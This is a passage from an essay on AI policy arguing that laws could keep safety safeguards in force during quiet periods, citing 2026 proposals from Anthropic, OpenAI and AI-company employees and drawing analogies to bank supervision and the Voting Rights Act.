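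Laws and permanent institutions could protect safeguards during periods when nobody is paying attention. Several proposals from the industry would move decisions in that direction:

- In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.
- OpenAI argued the same month that democratic governments, and not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
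- In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported.
- In November Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much more powerful model to build the next one. Nolan notes that Anthropic itself will try only 14 days.

These are requests and experiments, so they don't yet protect anything through a quiet period. A company can't rewrite a law the way Anthropic rewrote its policy, but legislators can weaken one, as Congress weakened bank supervision in 2018.

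A permanent rule can stay in force after the reasons for it are gone, so laws also need conditions for relaxing protections. If the Voting Rights Act had required Congress to update its formula at each renewal, the Supreme Court would have had one less reason to strike the formula down.
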